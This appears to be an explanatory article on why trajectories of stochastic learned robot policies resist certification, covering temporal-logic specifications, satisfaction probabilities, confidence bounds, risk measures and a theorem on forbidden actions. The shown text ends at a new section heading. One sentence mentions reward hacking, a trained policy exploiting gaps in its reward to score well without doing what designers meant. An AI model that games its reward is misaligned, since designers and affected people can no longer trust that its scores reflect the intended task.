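# Learned Stochastic Robot Policies: Why Individual Trajectories Resist Certification, and What a Probabilistic Guarantee Requires

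## What is a stochastic learned robot policy, and what is there to certify?

A robot policy is a function that maps what a robot observes to what it does next. The observations are usually camera images and joint positions, and the actions are commands to the joints or the hand. In a learned policy, a neural network computes this function. Developers train the network on recorded movements until its output resembles them, rather than writing rules for the task. Many of the recordings come from people who steered a robot through the task by remote control.

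A policy is deterministic if the same observation always leads to the same action. It is stochastic if it draws the action at random from a probability distribution that depends on the observation. Stochastic policies are common among the large networks that now control robot arms and humanoids, and their randomness makes it harder to guarantee how a robot will behave near people.

### The loop of observing and acting

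A policy runs in a loop. *Physical AI*, a survey of the field (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), describes one pass: sensors measure the robot's body and surroundings, a model selects an action, a controller turns the action into commands, and motors apply them. Engineers call each pass a control step. Each action changes the world and therefore what the robot observes afterwards, so a small difference early in a run can lead to very different events later.

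A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run. The state is the physical situation, meaning the positions and speeds of the robot, the objects and any people nearby. The policy receives only observations of the state. Gao and colleagues point out that a camera image may show an object's shape but leave its mass and friction uncertain. A rollout is one test run of a policy, in simulation or on a real robot, and it produces one trajectory.

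Suppose a robot arm carries a mug of hot water past a seated person and puts it on a tray. The 20-second run has 200 evenly spaced control steps. The requirement is that the arm and the mug stay at least 10 cm from the person throughout, and that the mug is standing on the tray at the end. Every trajectory either meets this requirement or violates it. If the mug passes 9 cm from the person's shoulder for a single step, the trajectory violates the requirement, even if the mug then reaches the tray without spilling.

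### How a policy turns noise into movement

Diffusion policies and flow policies, two closely related kinds of stochastic policy, start from random numbers and refine them into a movement. The output is usually an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the network produces all at once.

To train a common form of flow policy, a program mixes a chunk of actions from a demonstration with a chunk of pure noise of the same size, in some proportion. The network receives the mixture, the proportion and the observation that went with the demonstration, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the demonstrated actions. After many such examples, it can predict a direction for any mixture, including ones for which no demonstration exists.

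At run time, the program has no demonstration to aim at, so it relies on the network for a direction. It draws a chunk of noise x from a normal distribution and sets a counter τ to 0. The network computes a direction v(x, τ, o) from the current chunk, the counter and the observation o. With five passes, the program updates the chunk by x ← x + v/5, raises τ by 1/5 and repeats until τ reaches 1. The final x is the action chunk. Diffusion policies also remove noise over several passes, and some versions add a little fresh noise along the way.

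In the flow version, the only randomness is in the initial noise sample. The same observation and noise give the same action chunk, so we can treat the policy as a deterministic function of these two inputs. Its output distribution is hard to analyse because evaluating the function takes several passes through a very large network.

*π0.7* (2026), by Ai, Amin and colleagues at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, describes a policy that generates chunks of 50 steps in five passes. The robot executes the first 15 or 25 steps before switching to a new chunk. Most of the company's robots run at 50 steps a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement and the robot uses the first 0.3 or 0.5 seconds.

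Policies output actions in chunks partly because computation is slow. *Embodied Foundation Models at the Edge* (Grover, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), a survey on running such models on robots' own hardware, reports that simple multi-step diffusion controllers make only one or two decisions a second. It also cites a method that raised the rate from roughly 1.5 to more than 60 a second by compressing the controller's multiple passes into one.

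A chunk is always based on a slightly old observation. Ai and colleagues train their policy to handle simulated delays of up to 12 steps, or 240 milliseconds on a robot that runs at 50 steps a second. A hand moving at half a metre per second covers 12 cm in that time, which is more than the whole clearance in the mug example.

Suppose the policy in the mug example draws a chunk of 20 steps and executes the first 10, so it draws once a second and 20 times in a run. An arm with seven joints and a gripper needs eight numbers per step, so each draw takes 160 random numbers and a complete run takes 3,200. This count excludes any uncertainty outside the computer.

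### Why designers accept the randomness

There are often several good ways to do one task. Suppose that half the demonstrators carried the mug 30 cm in front of the seated person and the other half carried it 30 cm behind. If a network must give a single answer, and its training penalises the squared distance from the demonstrations, the best answer is their average, which leads straight into the person. A network that represents a distribution can instead put about half its probability on each route and almost none on the space between them, so each draw almost always sends the arm along one of the two routes.

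Ai and colleagues designed their system partly for this reason. They write that naive training on demonstrations that differ in strategy and quality yields a model that averages the different modes and performs poorly. They use flow matching (the training method sketched above) because it can capture several modes. They also label each training example with its speed, its quality and whether the robot made a mistake, and at run time they prompt for a fast run of the highest quality with no mistakes. The prompt narrows the range of likely behaviors, and the noise determines which of them the robot produces.

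The designers want the range of good answers, and the randomness comes with it. They could make the policy deterministic by using the same noise at every draw, but chance outside the policy would still affect the run.

### From images and words to actions

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the mug on the tray" and outputs robot actions. Developers usually start from a vision-language model, a network already trained to relate images and text using large collections of both, and adapt it to robot control. They hope its general knowledge carries over, so that the robot recognises a tray it has never seen.

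π0.7 has about five billion parameters, four billion of them in the vision-language part, which takes in up to four camera views with a few seconds of history. A smaller network of 860 million parameters, the "action expert", takes the larger network's internal activity as input and uses flow matching to turn noise into action chunks. Other VLAs, such as RT-2 and OpenVLA, produce actions as a string of discrete symbols, the way a chatbot produces words.

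π0.7 can randomly sample images as well as action chunks. In some configurations, a separate image generator produces pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds ahead, and the policy takes these as part of its prompt. The system generates new pictures whenever the sub-task changes, and otherwise every four seconds. Another model may supply the sub-tasks, such as "open the fridge door". These parts run in parallel, and the policy uses the latest picture and sub-task available, so the course of a run can also depend on which computation finishes first.

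By late 2026, several companies had released models of this general type to customers. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (13 October 2026) announced that outside developers could upload their own data, adapt one of the company's latest models and run it over the internet. One use it describes is a wheel loader in commercial operation in Utah that fills a dump truck with nobody in the loader's cab.

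Google DeepMind's current model is Gemini Robotics 2, a VLA that can control an entire humanoid, including its legs and fingers. In July, Parada (2026) presented it in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* and said that early-access partners could use it, along with a smaller version that runs on the robot without a network connection. A companion model for reasoning and planning can bring the robot to a safe stop if someone comes too close.

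The newest of the group is Nvidia's GR00T 2, which Docca (2026) introduced on 9 November in *Practice Makes Precise*. Nvidia calls it a "world action model", a near relative of the VLA. According to Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots a hacer* (2026), it predicts video of the next few seconds and the movements that would bring them about, then carries out those movements. Nvidia plans to release the model's weights in December 2026. Foxconn is already using it to automate server manufacturing.

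### Where chance enters a run

If the arm carries the mug past the person twice, the two trajectories will differ for several reasons, including the policy's own sampling.

- The policy draws fresh noise for every chunk, and in a system like π0.7 it may draw subgoal pictures as well.
- The starting scene varies: where the person sits, how full the mug is, which way its handle points, how the light falls.
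- Sensors are noisy, and they report at different rates and with different delays.
- Contact is hard to predict. A wet handle slips, hot water sloshes and shifts the weight, and the camera shows neither friction nor mass.
- Timing fluctuates. Grover and colleagues list irregular delays in the operating system and non-deterministic execution on shared processors among the causes of unstable control. When the model runs in a remote data centre the network adds its own delays, and Physical Intelligence reports connection problems at some of its early users.
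- The person may lean forward, reach for a phone or turn to see what the robot is doing.

These causes combine, and an observer often cannot tell from the outcome which of them contributed. Gao and colleagues discuss a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been unsuitable, or the movement may have come too late.

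Some of these sources are also better understood than others. The designers know the distribution of the policy's noise exactly because they chose it. Engineers can estimate a sensor's error distribution fairly well from laboratory measurements. There is no agreed distribution for how seated people move near a robot with hot water, and that distribution would presumably change once people got used to the robot. A probability for the mug run therefore means little until we know which of these sources it covers.

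Certification therefore has to cover more than the policy. The 10 cm requirement concerns distances in a room, which depend on the network, the arm, the controller, the mug and the person together. A policy that meets the requirement on one arm could violate it on another that brakes more slowly.

### Three claims about the mug

The weakest claim is that the robot usually succeeds, and developers' announcements mostly contain claims of this kind. Docca reports that GR00T 2 reached an average success rate of 71% across 50 tasks after one demonstration per task, and 95% after five. These figures describe those tasks under those test conditions, and Infobae reports, citing Nvidia's documentation, that the 50 tasks came from those on which the model had already passed 80% success after five demonstrations. An average can also hide large differences between tasks. In Nvidia's tests, a humanoid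 served popcorn in all 48 trials but succeeded in fewer than half when it had to wipe up a liquid with a towel under its foot. And a success rate counts completed tasks, so a run in which the mug reached the tray after grazing the person's sleeve could well count as a success.

A stronger claim is that the robot meets the written requirement, including the 10 cm and the tray, with probability at least p. This claim covers future runs as well as past ones, and it explicitly allows for violations. If the robot serves 20 mugs a day, a p of 0.95 is compatible with one violation a day on average, and a p of 0.999 with one every 50 days. A single run can neither confirm nor refute the claim, because it concerns the whole distribution of trajectories. We also can't tell from it whether the robot will meet the requirement with the mug it is carrying past the person now, only that this run comes from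 a process with a certain record or proof behind it.

The strongest claim is that every run meets the requirement, and a single violation refutes it. Software engineers are used to claims of this form. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes model checking, in which a program explores every possible execution of a discrete model of a system. The program either confirms that all executions satisfy the specification or produces one that does not. The paper adds that deep neural networks have proved difficult to analyze with traditional methods of this kind.

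For the mug, "every run" would have to cover every noise sample the policy might draw, every starting scene and everything the person might do. No robot could satisfy the claim without some limit on the person's movements, because someone who lunges at the arm from 15 cm away will get within 10 cm of it whatever the policy does. Even a claim about every run therefore has to specify which scenes and human movements it includes.

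## How does succeeding on average differ from satisfying a specification with a stated probability?

The mug requirement is so far written only in English, so before a computer can check trajectories against it, someone has to decide which quantities to measure, when, and against what limits. Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for writing down these decisions. Maler and Ničković introduced it in 2004 and used it to check the signals of simulated systems. One of their examples requires a signal's absolute value to stay below 6 at all times and, whenever a trigger switches on, to drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300.

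### The mug requirement as a formula

Let d be the distance in centimetres between the person and the nearest part of the arm or mug. Let s be how far the mug's base lies inside the edge of the tray, also in centimetres, with a negative value while any part of the base is outside. The requirement then reads:

always₀₋₂₀ (d ≥ 10) and eventually₁₉₋₂₀ (s ≥ 0)

The subscripts are times in seconds. "Always" means the inequality holds at every moment of the interval, and "eventually" means it holds at one or more moments. The tray condition covers only the last second because, with an interval from 0 to 20, a run would pass even if the robot put the mug down at second 12 and then knocked it onto the floor. A complete version would also limit the mug's tilt and its height above the tray.

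STL also has an "until" operator. The formula "d ≥ 10 until s ≥ 0" expresses a reach-avoid property, which requires that the mug reach the tray and that nothing come too close to the person before it does. This requirement is weaker than the one above because it doesn't limit how close the arm may come to the person after the mug has arrived, when the arm still has to withdraw past them.

The robustness value is a single number that measures by how much a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula. Each inequality contributes its margin, here d − 10 or s. "Always" and "and" take the smallest of the values they cover, "eventually" and "or" take the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. *Feedback Motion Planning for Stochastic Nonlinear Systems with Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out these rules and counts a value of exactly zero as satisfied.

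Here are two made-up trajectories, sampled at six moments:

| Time (s) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 19 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A: d (cm) | 60 | 32 | 14 | 25 | 48 | 50 |
| Run A: s (cm) | −80 | −55 | −30 | −10 | 1 | 3 |
| Run B: d (cm) | 60 | 30 | 9 | 28 | 50 | 52 |
| Run B: s (cm) | −80 | −50 | −28 | −8 | 4 | 5 |

In run A, the smallest distance from the person is 14 cm, a margin of 4 cm, and the best tray position in the last second is 3 cm inside the edge. The robustness value is the smaller of these two margins, 3. In run B, the arm comes within 9 cm of the person at second 10, a margin of −1 cm, and the mug ends up 5 cm inside the edge, so the robustness value is −1. The average distance from the person is about 38 cm in both runs, so a score that added average distance and final position would rank B first for its better mug position, although B violates the requirement.

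Fainekos and Pappas, in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, gave this kind of number a geometric meaning. For a trajectory that satisfies the formula, the robustness value is at most the radius of the widest tube around it in which every trajectory also satisfies the formula. So if the measurements of d and s in run A are off by less than 3 cm at every moment, the true trajectory satisfies the requirement too.

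The number depends on choices of scale. If a formula also limits tilt, the rules compare degrees with centimetres, so the designer has to decide how many degrees count as one centimetre. The number also leaves out margins in time. A mug that arrives well inside the tray at 19.9 seconds has a large margin in space, but a delay of a fifth of a second would make it late. Donzé and Maler (2010) defined a separate robustness for time in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*.

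### A probability over whole trajectories

The distributions of the sources of chance in a run determine a probability for every set of possible trajectories. The satisfaction probability is the probability of the set of trajectories that satisfy the formula. Lindemann, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications*, prove that this probability always exists when time advances in steps. In continuous time they need extra conditions, such as requiring all of the formula's time intervals to be finite.

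Computer scientists write such probabilities into formulas with a probability operator. The operator belongs to PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic), one of the main languages in *Probabilistic Model Checking*, a 2025 survey by Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker. PCTL was originally defined for Markov chains, in which the distribution of the next state depends only on the present state. The formula P≥0.999(φ) is true in a state exactly when the trajectories that start there and satisfy φ have a total probability of at least 0.999.

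The operator therefore applies to a situation rather than to a single run. For the mug, P≥0.999(always₀₋₂₀ d ≥ 10) might be true when the person sits a metre from the arm's route and false when they sit 20 cm from it. A designer can also nest operators, for example by requiring a 0.99 probability that the robot never enters a state from which it has less than a 99.9% chance of stopping within two seconds.

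### The same 95% in every scene, or 0% in one scene in twenty

A test report usually gives one success rate for many starting scenes, which is an average over them:

P(φ) = the sum over all scenes of P(scene) × P(φ given the scene)

Suppose the mug robot satisfies its requirement in 95% of runs. It could have the same 0.95 probability of doing so in every scene, but it would have the same average if it satisfied the requirement every time in 19 scenes out of 20 and never in the twentieth, where the person sits in a low armchair and the robot misjudges where their head is.

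If someone always sits in the armchair, the first robot comes too close about once in 20 visits, and the second does so on every visit. A second attempt helps with the first robot, since two independent attempts both fail only once in 400 times, but it doesn't help with the second. If armchairs go from one scene in 20 to one in five, the second robot's average success rate falls to 80%, while the first robot's stays at 95%.

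Telling the two robots apart requires running each scene more than once. With ten runs per scene, the first robot succeeds in all ten runs in about 60% of scenes and almost never fails all ten in any scene. The second succeeds in all ten runs in 95% of scenes and fails all ten in the rest.

Simulated tests raise the same issue less obviously. *Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (Vincent, Feldman and Schwager, 2023) lists three things a simulator may draw at random: how the state changes from step to step, the starting conditions, and the simulation's parameters. In one of the paper's experiments, a robot hand handles an egg of uncertain mass and friction. A simulator can draw a new friction value for each run, but a robot in a kitchen may lift the same mug every morning. A satisfaction probability of 0.95 over friction values could mean that the robot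 works in 95% of kitchens and fails daily in the others.

A stronger claim would require P(φ given the scene) to be at least p for every scene in the stated operating conditions. PCTL claims about every starting state have this form. The stronger claim is much harder to establish from test data, and a theorem limits what statistics can show about it without further assumptions.

### From one step to a working life

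Suppose an engineer shows that the distance is at least 10 cm with probability 0.999 at each of the 200 control steps of a run. The probability that it is at least 10 cm at all 200 steps can be considerably lower.

The union bound limits the probability that at least one step violates the distance requirement to the sum of the per-step probabilities, 200 × 0.001 = 0.2, whether or not the steps are independent. So the run satisfies the requirement with probability at least 0.80. If the steps are independent, that probability is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.82. If all the violations fall in the same runs, so that one run in a thousand violates the requirement at every step, the probability is 0.999.

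Real violations fall between these extremes, because an arm that is too close at one step is usually still too close at the next. If runs average 0.2 violating steps and each violating run contains five of them, only 4% of runs violate the requirement. An engineer who doesn't know how violations cluster, and wants the whole run to satisfy the requirement with probability 0.999, has to show that the violation probability at each step is at most 5 in a million. An "eventually" requirement is much less demanding, because the condition has to hold at only one step in the interval. The probability that a run satisfies the tray condition is therefore at least as high as the probability that the condition holds at the most favourable step.

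The union bound also gets looser as checks become more frequent. At 50 steps a second, the 20-second run has 1,000 steps, so the sum reaches 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. But less frequent checks can miss the closest approach. At ten steps a second, a hand that approaches and withdraws at half a metre per second can come 2.5 cm closer between two checks than at either of them. In continuous time there are infinitely many moments, and Ma and colleagues point out that the union bound then breaks down.

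Their alternative starts from a planned trajectory without noise and bounds the largest deviation from it over the entire run. It then shrinks every permitted region by that bound. If the deviation stays below 4 cm throughout with probability 0.9999, a plan that keeps 14 cm from the person satisfies the 10 cm requirement with at least that probability. The calculation needs equations for the robot's motion and a bound on the size of the noise.

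If a robot satisfies its specification with probability 0.99 in each run, the probability that it does so in all of 100 independent runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To reach 0.99 for the whole series, it needs a probability of about 0.9999 in each run. A robot that serves 20 mugs a day makes 7,300 runs a year. At 0.999 per run, its chance of a year without a violation is less than one in a thousand.

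If each run carries the same risk, however small, and the runs are independent, the probability of never violating the specification tends to zero as the runs continue. It stays above zero only if the risk per run falls fast enough for the sum over all future runs to be finite. A claim about a machine in continuous service must therefore specify a time period or a failure rate. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that engineers of safety-critical systems use both, and that the technical standards in this area set acceptable probabilities or rates of failure.

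Independence matters between runs as much as it does between steps. Take 100 homes with a robot each. In 99 of them the robot always keeps its distance, and in one it never does, because of where the resident's chair stands. The average is 0.99 per run, as before, but a randomly chosen home has a 99% chance of 100 clean runs, instead of the 37% it would have if runs were independent. And if every robot runs the same model, one unusual situation can make many of them fail at once, so multiplying their individual failure probabilities may badly understate the chance that they fail together.

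### Treating people as random or as adversaries

The seated person's behavior is the hardest part of the satisfaction probability to justify. Suppose people sit still in 98% of runs and lean forward in the other 2%. The robot keeps its distance with probability 0.999 when they sit still and 0.5 when they lean forward. If the person's behavior is treated as random, the satisfaction probability is 0.98 × 0.999 + 0.02 × 0.5, or about 0.989. If the claim has to hold whichever way the person behaves, the satisfaction probability is the lower of the two values, 0.5.

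Models that combine both kinds of uncertainty have existed for decades. A Markov decision process includes events that have probabilities and choices that have none assigned. The analyst computes the lowest probability of satisfying the specification across all possible ways of making those choices. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe how computer security researchers represent an attacker's options as such choices. They also cover stochastic games, in which several agents with different aims act in a random environment.

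The worst-case probability of satisfying the specification also depends on what the person can see before acting. The policy that learned both routes passes in front of the person in half of the runs and behind in the other half. A person who decides beforehand to lean forward gets too close to the arm in about half of the runs. One who waits to see which way the arm goes, and then leans towards it, can get too close in all of them. The worst-case probability is therefore 0.5 for the first person and 0 for the second, although the policy is the same.

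A probability model of how people move can become wrong when their habits change, and a guarantee against every possible movement is unachievable because no robot can keep its distance from someone who is free to lunge at it. A workable claim probably has to combine the two approaches, taking the worst case over a stated set of human movements and using probabilities for the policy's noise and the sensors. The set has to be broad enough to include people who stumble and children who grab.

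### The probability and the confidence in it

Claims based on test runs involve two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The satisfaction probability p is the chance that the robot meets the specification in its operating conditions, while the confidence measures how reliably the test procedure produces a correct bound on p. A confidence level is needed because the tests are a random sample, and an unlucky sample can make a poor robot look good. Vincent and colleagues let the user choose an error rate δ, and their bounds are then correct with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of test runs.

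Ma and colleagues report that a four-legged robot completed its task in all 50 of their hardware trials. If its probability of success, p, were below 0.942, the chance of 50 successes in 50 independent trials would be less than 5%. So the trials support a p of at least 0.942 with 95% confidence. The same trials also support a p of at least 0.912 with 99% confidence, or at least 0.986 with only 50% confidence. An advertised claim of "99% confidence" is therefore incomplete without p, as is one of "98.6% reliability" without the confidence level.

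More test runs allow a tighter bound or a higher confidence, but they do not make the robot more reliable. The confidence level also accounts only for chance variation in the test runs. Vincent and colleagues assume for their basic bounds that the simulator exactly represents the conditions the robot will encounter. If the simulated mug is never wet, a confidence of 99.9% does not account for how the robot handles a wet one.

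### Why a good expected reward settles so little

Robotics researchers often measure a policy's performance by its expected reward or cost. A function gives the robot points at each step, the points add up over a run, and the average over many runs is the policy's score. If a run costs 1 when it violates the specification and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. Under other scoring rules, a policy can score well on average and still be likely to violate the specification.

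Suppose one policy earns 8 points in every run and always keeps its distance from the person. Another moves faster and earns 10 points in nine runs out of ten, but in the tenth it passes too close and scores −5. The second policy averages 8.5, so a training method that maximises expected reward will choose it, even though it satisfies the specification with probability 0.9 instead of 1. The policies tie if the bad run scores −10, and a harsher penalty reverses the choice. But that threshold depends on how many points speed earns, so a designer who later raises the reward for speed can also change how often the best policy violates the specification.

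An average cost limits the probability of a violation if the cost is never negative and every violation has a cost of at least 1. By Markov's inequality, an expected cost of 0.02 then implies a violation probability of at most 2%. This inference doesn't work for scores that let good runs compensate for bad ones. Manganaris and colleagues add that, in training, a policy can exploit a gap in the reward function and score well without doing what the designer meant, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

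Lindemann and colleagues compared averages with satisfaction probabilities in the driving simulator CARLA. They trained four small neural networks to steer a car through a double left turn, and recorded 1,000 runs of each with random starting positions and noise in the steering. One specification required the car to stay within 2.25 metres of its path at all times. Of the two best networks, one had an average robustness of about 0.56 metres and satisfied the specification in 86.3% of runs. The other had a lower average, about 0.43 metres, but satisfied the specification in 97.5% of runs. The uncertainty ranges of the two averages overlap, so the ranking by average is not certain, but the averages don't show that the first network violates the specification more often.

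On a second specification, about how quickly the car returns after drifting off its path, the two networks had almost identical averages, but their satisfaction rates were 70.3% and 97.4%. The network with the higher rate was the one that had done worse on the first specification.

### Looking at the worst runs

A satisfaction probability counts violations without distinguishing a near miss from a collision. Lindemann and colleagues therefore apply two measures from finance to the robustness value. Their earlier paper, *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021), developed the approach for the first measure.

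Value-at-risk is a quantile of the cost of a run, where the cost is the negative of the robustness value, so a larger margin means a lower cost. At level 0.95, it is the smallest number that the cost stays at or below with probability at least 0.95. If it is −4 for the mug robot, the robot has a margin of at least 4 cm in at least 95% of runs. A value-at-risk of zero or less at this level is equivalent to a satisfaction probability of at least 0.95. Both measures describe the same distribution, but value-at-risk gives the margin for a chosen probability instead of the probability for a margin fixed at zero.

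Guaranteed margins can separate policies that a satisfaction rate cannot. On another CARLA specification, about the car's orientation, the two best networks both had no violations in 1,000 runs. At level 0.95, the first network had a guaranteed margin of 0.13 and the second had 0.32. At level 0.9, the first had the larger margin, 0.54 compared with 0.44. The first network did better in most runs but had a longer tail of runs that came close to a violation. A buyer who sees the margin at only one level could easily pick the wrong network for their purpose.

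Conditional value-at-risk reflects how bad the outcomes beyond the quantile are, which value-at-risk does not. For a continuous distribution, it is the average cost in the worst 5% of runs, or whatever share the user sets. Suppose two mug robots each have a margin of 5 cm in 95 runs out of 100. In the other five, the first robot passes the person at 9 cm each time, while the second passes at 9 cm four times and touches the person once. Both have a satisfaction probability of 0.95 and a value-at-risk of −5, but the conditional value-at-risk is 1 for the first and 2.8 for the second.

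Estimating conditional value-at-risk takes a lot of data. With 1,000 runs, Lindemann and colleagues bounded it between about −2 and 1.8 metres for one network, a range too wide to be useful, and they did not use it in the rest of the comparison. Its meaning also depends on the specification. In the mug example, a light touch on the sleeve and a blow to the face both give a distance of 0 cm and a robustness value of −10. The specification would have to include the arm's speed or the force of contact to tell them apart.

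### When the average is enough

Many tasks don't need a probabilistic guarantee. A robot that sorts socks can drop one and pick it up again. Each failure causes a short delay, and the delays add up, so the total delay over 10,000 socks will probably be close to 10,000 times the average per sock. Someone running a laundry should care about that total.

Suppose one policy attempts 60 socks an hour and succeeds with 95% of them, while a more careful one attempts 50 and succeeds with 99%. The first sorts 57 an hour and drops 3, and the second sorts 49.5 and drops 0.5. The faster policy is better as long as a dropped sock costs less than three sorted ones are worth. A formal specification and a bound on the probability of satisfying it would add expense here without changing the decision.

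This reasoning requires that failures can be undone, or at least offset by successes, and that the people who suffer the failures share in the benefits. A scald meets neither condition, because no number of delivered mugs compensates the person who was burned, and that person may have had no say in how fast the robot moved. The reasoning is also weaker when failures concentrate in a few scenes, because a retry will then fail in the same way and the same people will suffer each time.

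Many robots do harmless and dangerous things in the same run. The mug formula combines a tray condition, whose failure leaves someone without a drink, with a distance condition, whose failure could injure them. With a single probability for the whole formula, either failure counts as the same violation. Ma and colleagues minimise the expected cost subject to a specification that must hold with at least a given probability, a form that can keep the two failures separate. For the mug, the tray condition could go into the expected cost, and the 10 cm distance condition would remain as the specification with its own probability.

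## Can every trajectory of a stochastic policy be guaranteed?

A guarantee about every trajectory can be sure, meaning that no possible trajectory violates the specification, or almost sure, meaning that violating trajectories may exist but their total probability is zero. For example, if the arm's deviation from its path is normally distributed, a deviation of exactly 8 cm is possible but has probability zero, because the distribution is continuous.

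Which trajectories are possible depends on the support of each distribution, roughly the set of outcomes it can produce. *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs* (Mallik and Žikelić, 2026) defines a path as a sequence in which every new state lies in the support of the distribution for that step. For the mug, the two versions are nearly equivalent, because if one possible trajectory comes within 9.9 cm of the person, slightly different ones do too, and together they normally have a positive probability.

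### Noise without an upper limit

Suppose the planned path stays 18 cm from the person, which leaves 8 cm to spare. Suppose also that at each control step, a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm shifts the arm sideways. A normal distribution has positive density everywhere, so an error of more than 8 cm towards the person has a positive probability. The same holds for any unsafe region that the noise can reach in one step. More training or computing power can't reduce this probability to zero while the noise remains.

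The 8 cm margin is four standard deviations, and the probability of a larger error towards the person is 0.0000317 per step. If the errors at the 200 steps are independent, about 0.6% of runs violate the requirement, and the chance of at least one violation in 100 runs is 47%. If the error instead stays the same for the ten steps that the robot executes from each chunk, a run has only 20 independent errors, and these figures fall to about 0.06% and 6%.

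With a wider margin of 12 cm, a robot that makes 7,300 runs a year would violate the requirement about once in 700 years. An almost-sure guarantee is still impossible, but many people would accept that risk. However, the figure depends on the normal distribution being accurate six standard deviations from its mean, where nobody has data.

A better controller can't remove the risk either, because the noise acts after the controller has chosen its action. If the arm has to stay in a corridor with 8 cm on each side, the best the controller can do is aim for the middle. *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023) notes that a system with unbounded disturbances eventually leaves any bounded set with probability 1. The paper therefore bounds the probability of leaving within a fixed number of steps, as does *Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024).

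### Two routes and the motions between them

This argument applies directly to a policy that adds normal noise to a computed action. A diffusion or flow policy passes its noise through a network, which might turn every noise sample into a safe action. Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, prove that it cannot do so under four conditions:

- The noise comes from a connected region and has positive density almost everywhere in it.
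- In a fixed situation, the action changes continuously with the noise.
- The safe actions form at least two separate sets, with forbidden actions between them, and a small enough change to a forbidden action leaves it forbidden.
- The policy uses at least two of these sets, so some noise sample leads to each.

The policy then has a positive probability of producing a forbidden action, one that breaks a physical or environmental constraint. Soh and Lim call such an action an "action hallucination".

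To see why, suppose the policy outputs the mug's whole route at once. One noise sample sends the mug in front of the person and another sends it behind. As the first sample changes gradually into the second, the route changes continuously from front to back, so some sample in between must send the mug too close to the person. All noise samples close enough to that one also send the mug too close, and together they have a positive probability.

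The third condition depends on the task. If the arm can lift the mug over the person's head, a front route can change gradually into a rear one without coming too close. The safe routes then form a single connected set, and the theorem doesn't apply. Where it does apply, better perception won't help, because Soh and Lim's main results already assume that the policy knows the true state.

They also derive a lower bound on the probability of a forbidden action. Let 2W be the width of the gap between safe sets and L the most that the action can change per unit of noise. If set i has probability pᵢ and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the bound is

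P(forbidden) ≥ the sum over all safe sets of Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵢ) + W/L) − pᵢ

A small correction applies if L is valid only for typical noise samples. For two equally likely routes, the bound is 2Φ(W/L) − 1.

This example describes each mug route by its sideways offset alone and assumes that the person and the required clearance block a band 60 cm wide, so W is 30 cm. If one unit of noise shifts the route by at most 300 cm, at least 8% of routes are forbidden. With a limit of 3,000 cm, the minimum is 0.8%. Lowering the minimum to one in a million would require a limit of about 240 km per unit of noise. Such a network would still be mathematically continuous, but in practice it would act like a switch. The theorem therefore allows the probability of a forbidden route to be negligible, though not zero.

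A policy can also lower the bound by favouring one route. If it goes behind the person in only 1% of runs, the bound falls from 0.8% to about 0.05%. If it never goes behind, the theorem no longer applies, but the robot has no alternative when something blocks the route in front.

Soh and Lim tested the bound on small flow and diffusion networks with two-dimensional actions, where forbidden gaps separated strips of safe actions. They drew a million samples per configuration. The share of forbidden actions rose roughly in proportion to the number of strips and also rose with W/L. The results support the formula, but they don't show how often a full-size VLA produces forbidden actions.

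It is also unclear how often trained policies keep several separate options. Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, sampled many actions in deliberately ambiguous situations, such as pushing a T-shaped block from its axis of symmetry, and found that the actions formed a single cluster each time. But Patil, Biza and colleagues (2026), in *You've Got a Golden Ticket*, found a wide variety of routes when they ran a policy through an obstacle course with 300 different noise vectors. Some routes did not appear in the demonstrations.

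Soh and Lim suggest choosing the route by a discrete decision before generating the movement. This breaks the continuity, but the component that makes the decision then has to choose a feasible route. VLAs that output discrete symbols also fall outside the theorem, but the usual sampling formula gives every symbol a positive probability, so the robot can still draw an unsafe one unless the program excludes it.

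### Precise contact and long tasks

Some tasks are hard even when the safe actions form one connected set. To grasp a mug from the side, the hand must be at the right distance, upright and facing inwards. Soh and Lim represent such a grasp by seven numbers. Only two, the angle around the mug and the height, can vary freely, and the other five must be right to within a tolerance δ. The volume of acceptable actions is therefore proportional to δ⁵, so halving the tolerance makes it 32 times smaller.

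To keep succeeding, the policy must concentrate its probability accordingly, either by compressing a large region of noise into a small region of actions or by mapping many separate noise regions onto the same actions. An ideal flow policy is invertible, so it can only compress, but it can spread the compression over several passes. The number of passes it needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ. So for any fixed tolerance, this result still allows a high success rate, and it may explain why policies with several passes do well at precise tasks.

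The third barrier is that the chance of failure grows with the length of the task. At each draw, the policy must produce a safe action from which it can still reach the goal in the remaining time. If the probability of doing so is at most 0.999 in every state, the probability of succeeding on all 20 draws of a 20-draw task is at most 0.999²⁰, or about 0.98. The draws don't have to be independent, because the 0.999 limit applies regardless of what happened earlier.

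Longer chunks reduce the number of draws but make each one harder to get right. With short chunks, an arm that heads straight for the person from a metre away has not yet violated any condition and can still turn aside. It may also keep switching between the two routes until time runs out, which violates the tray condition instead of the distance condition.

### A proof of certainty that failed

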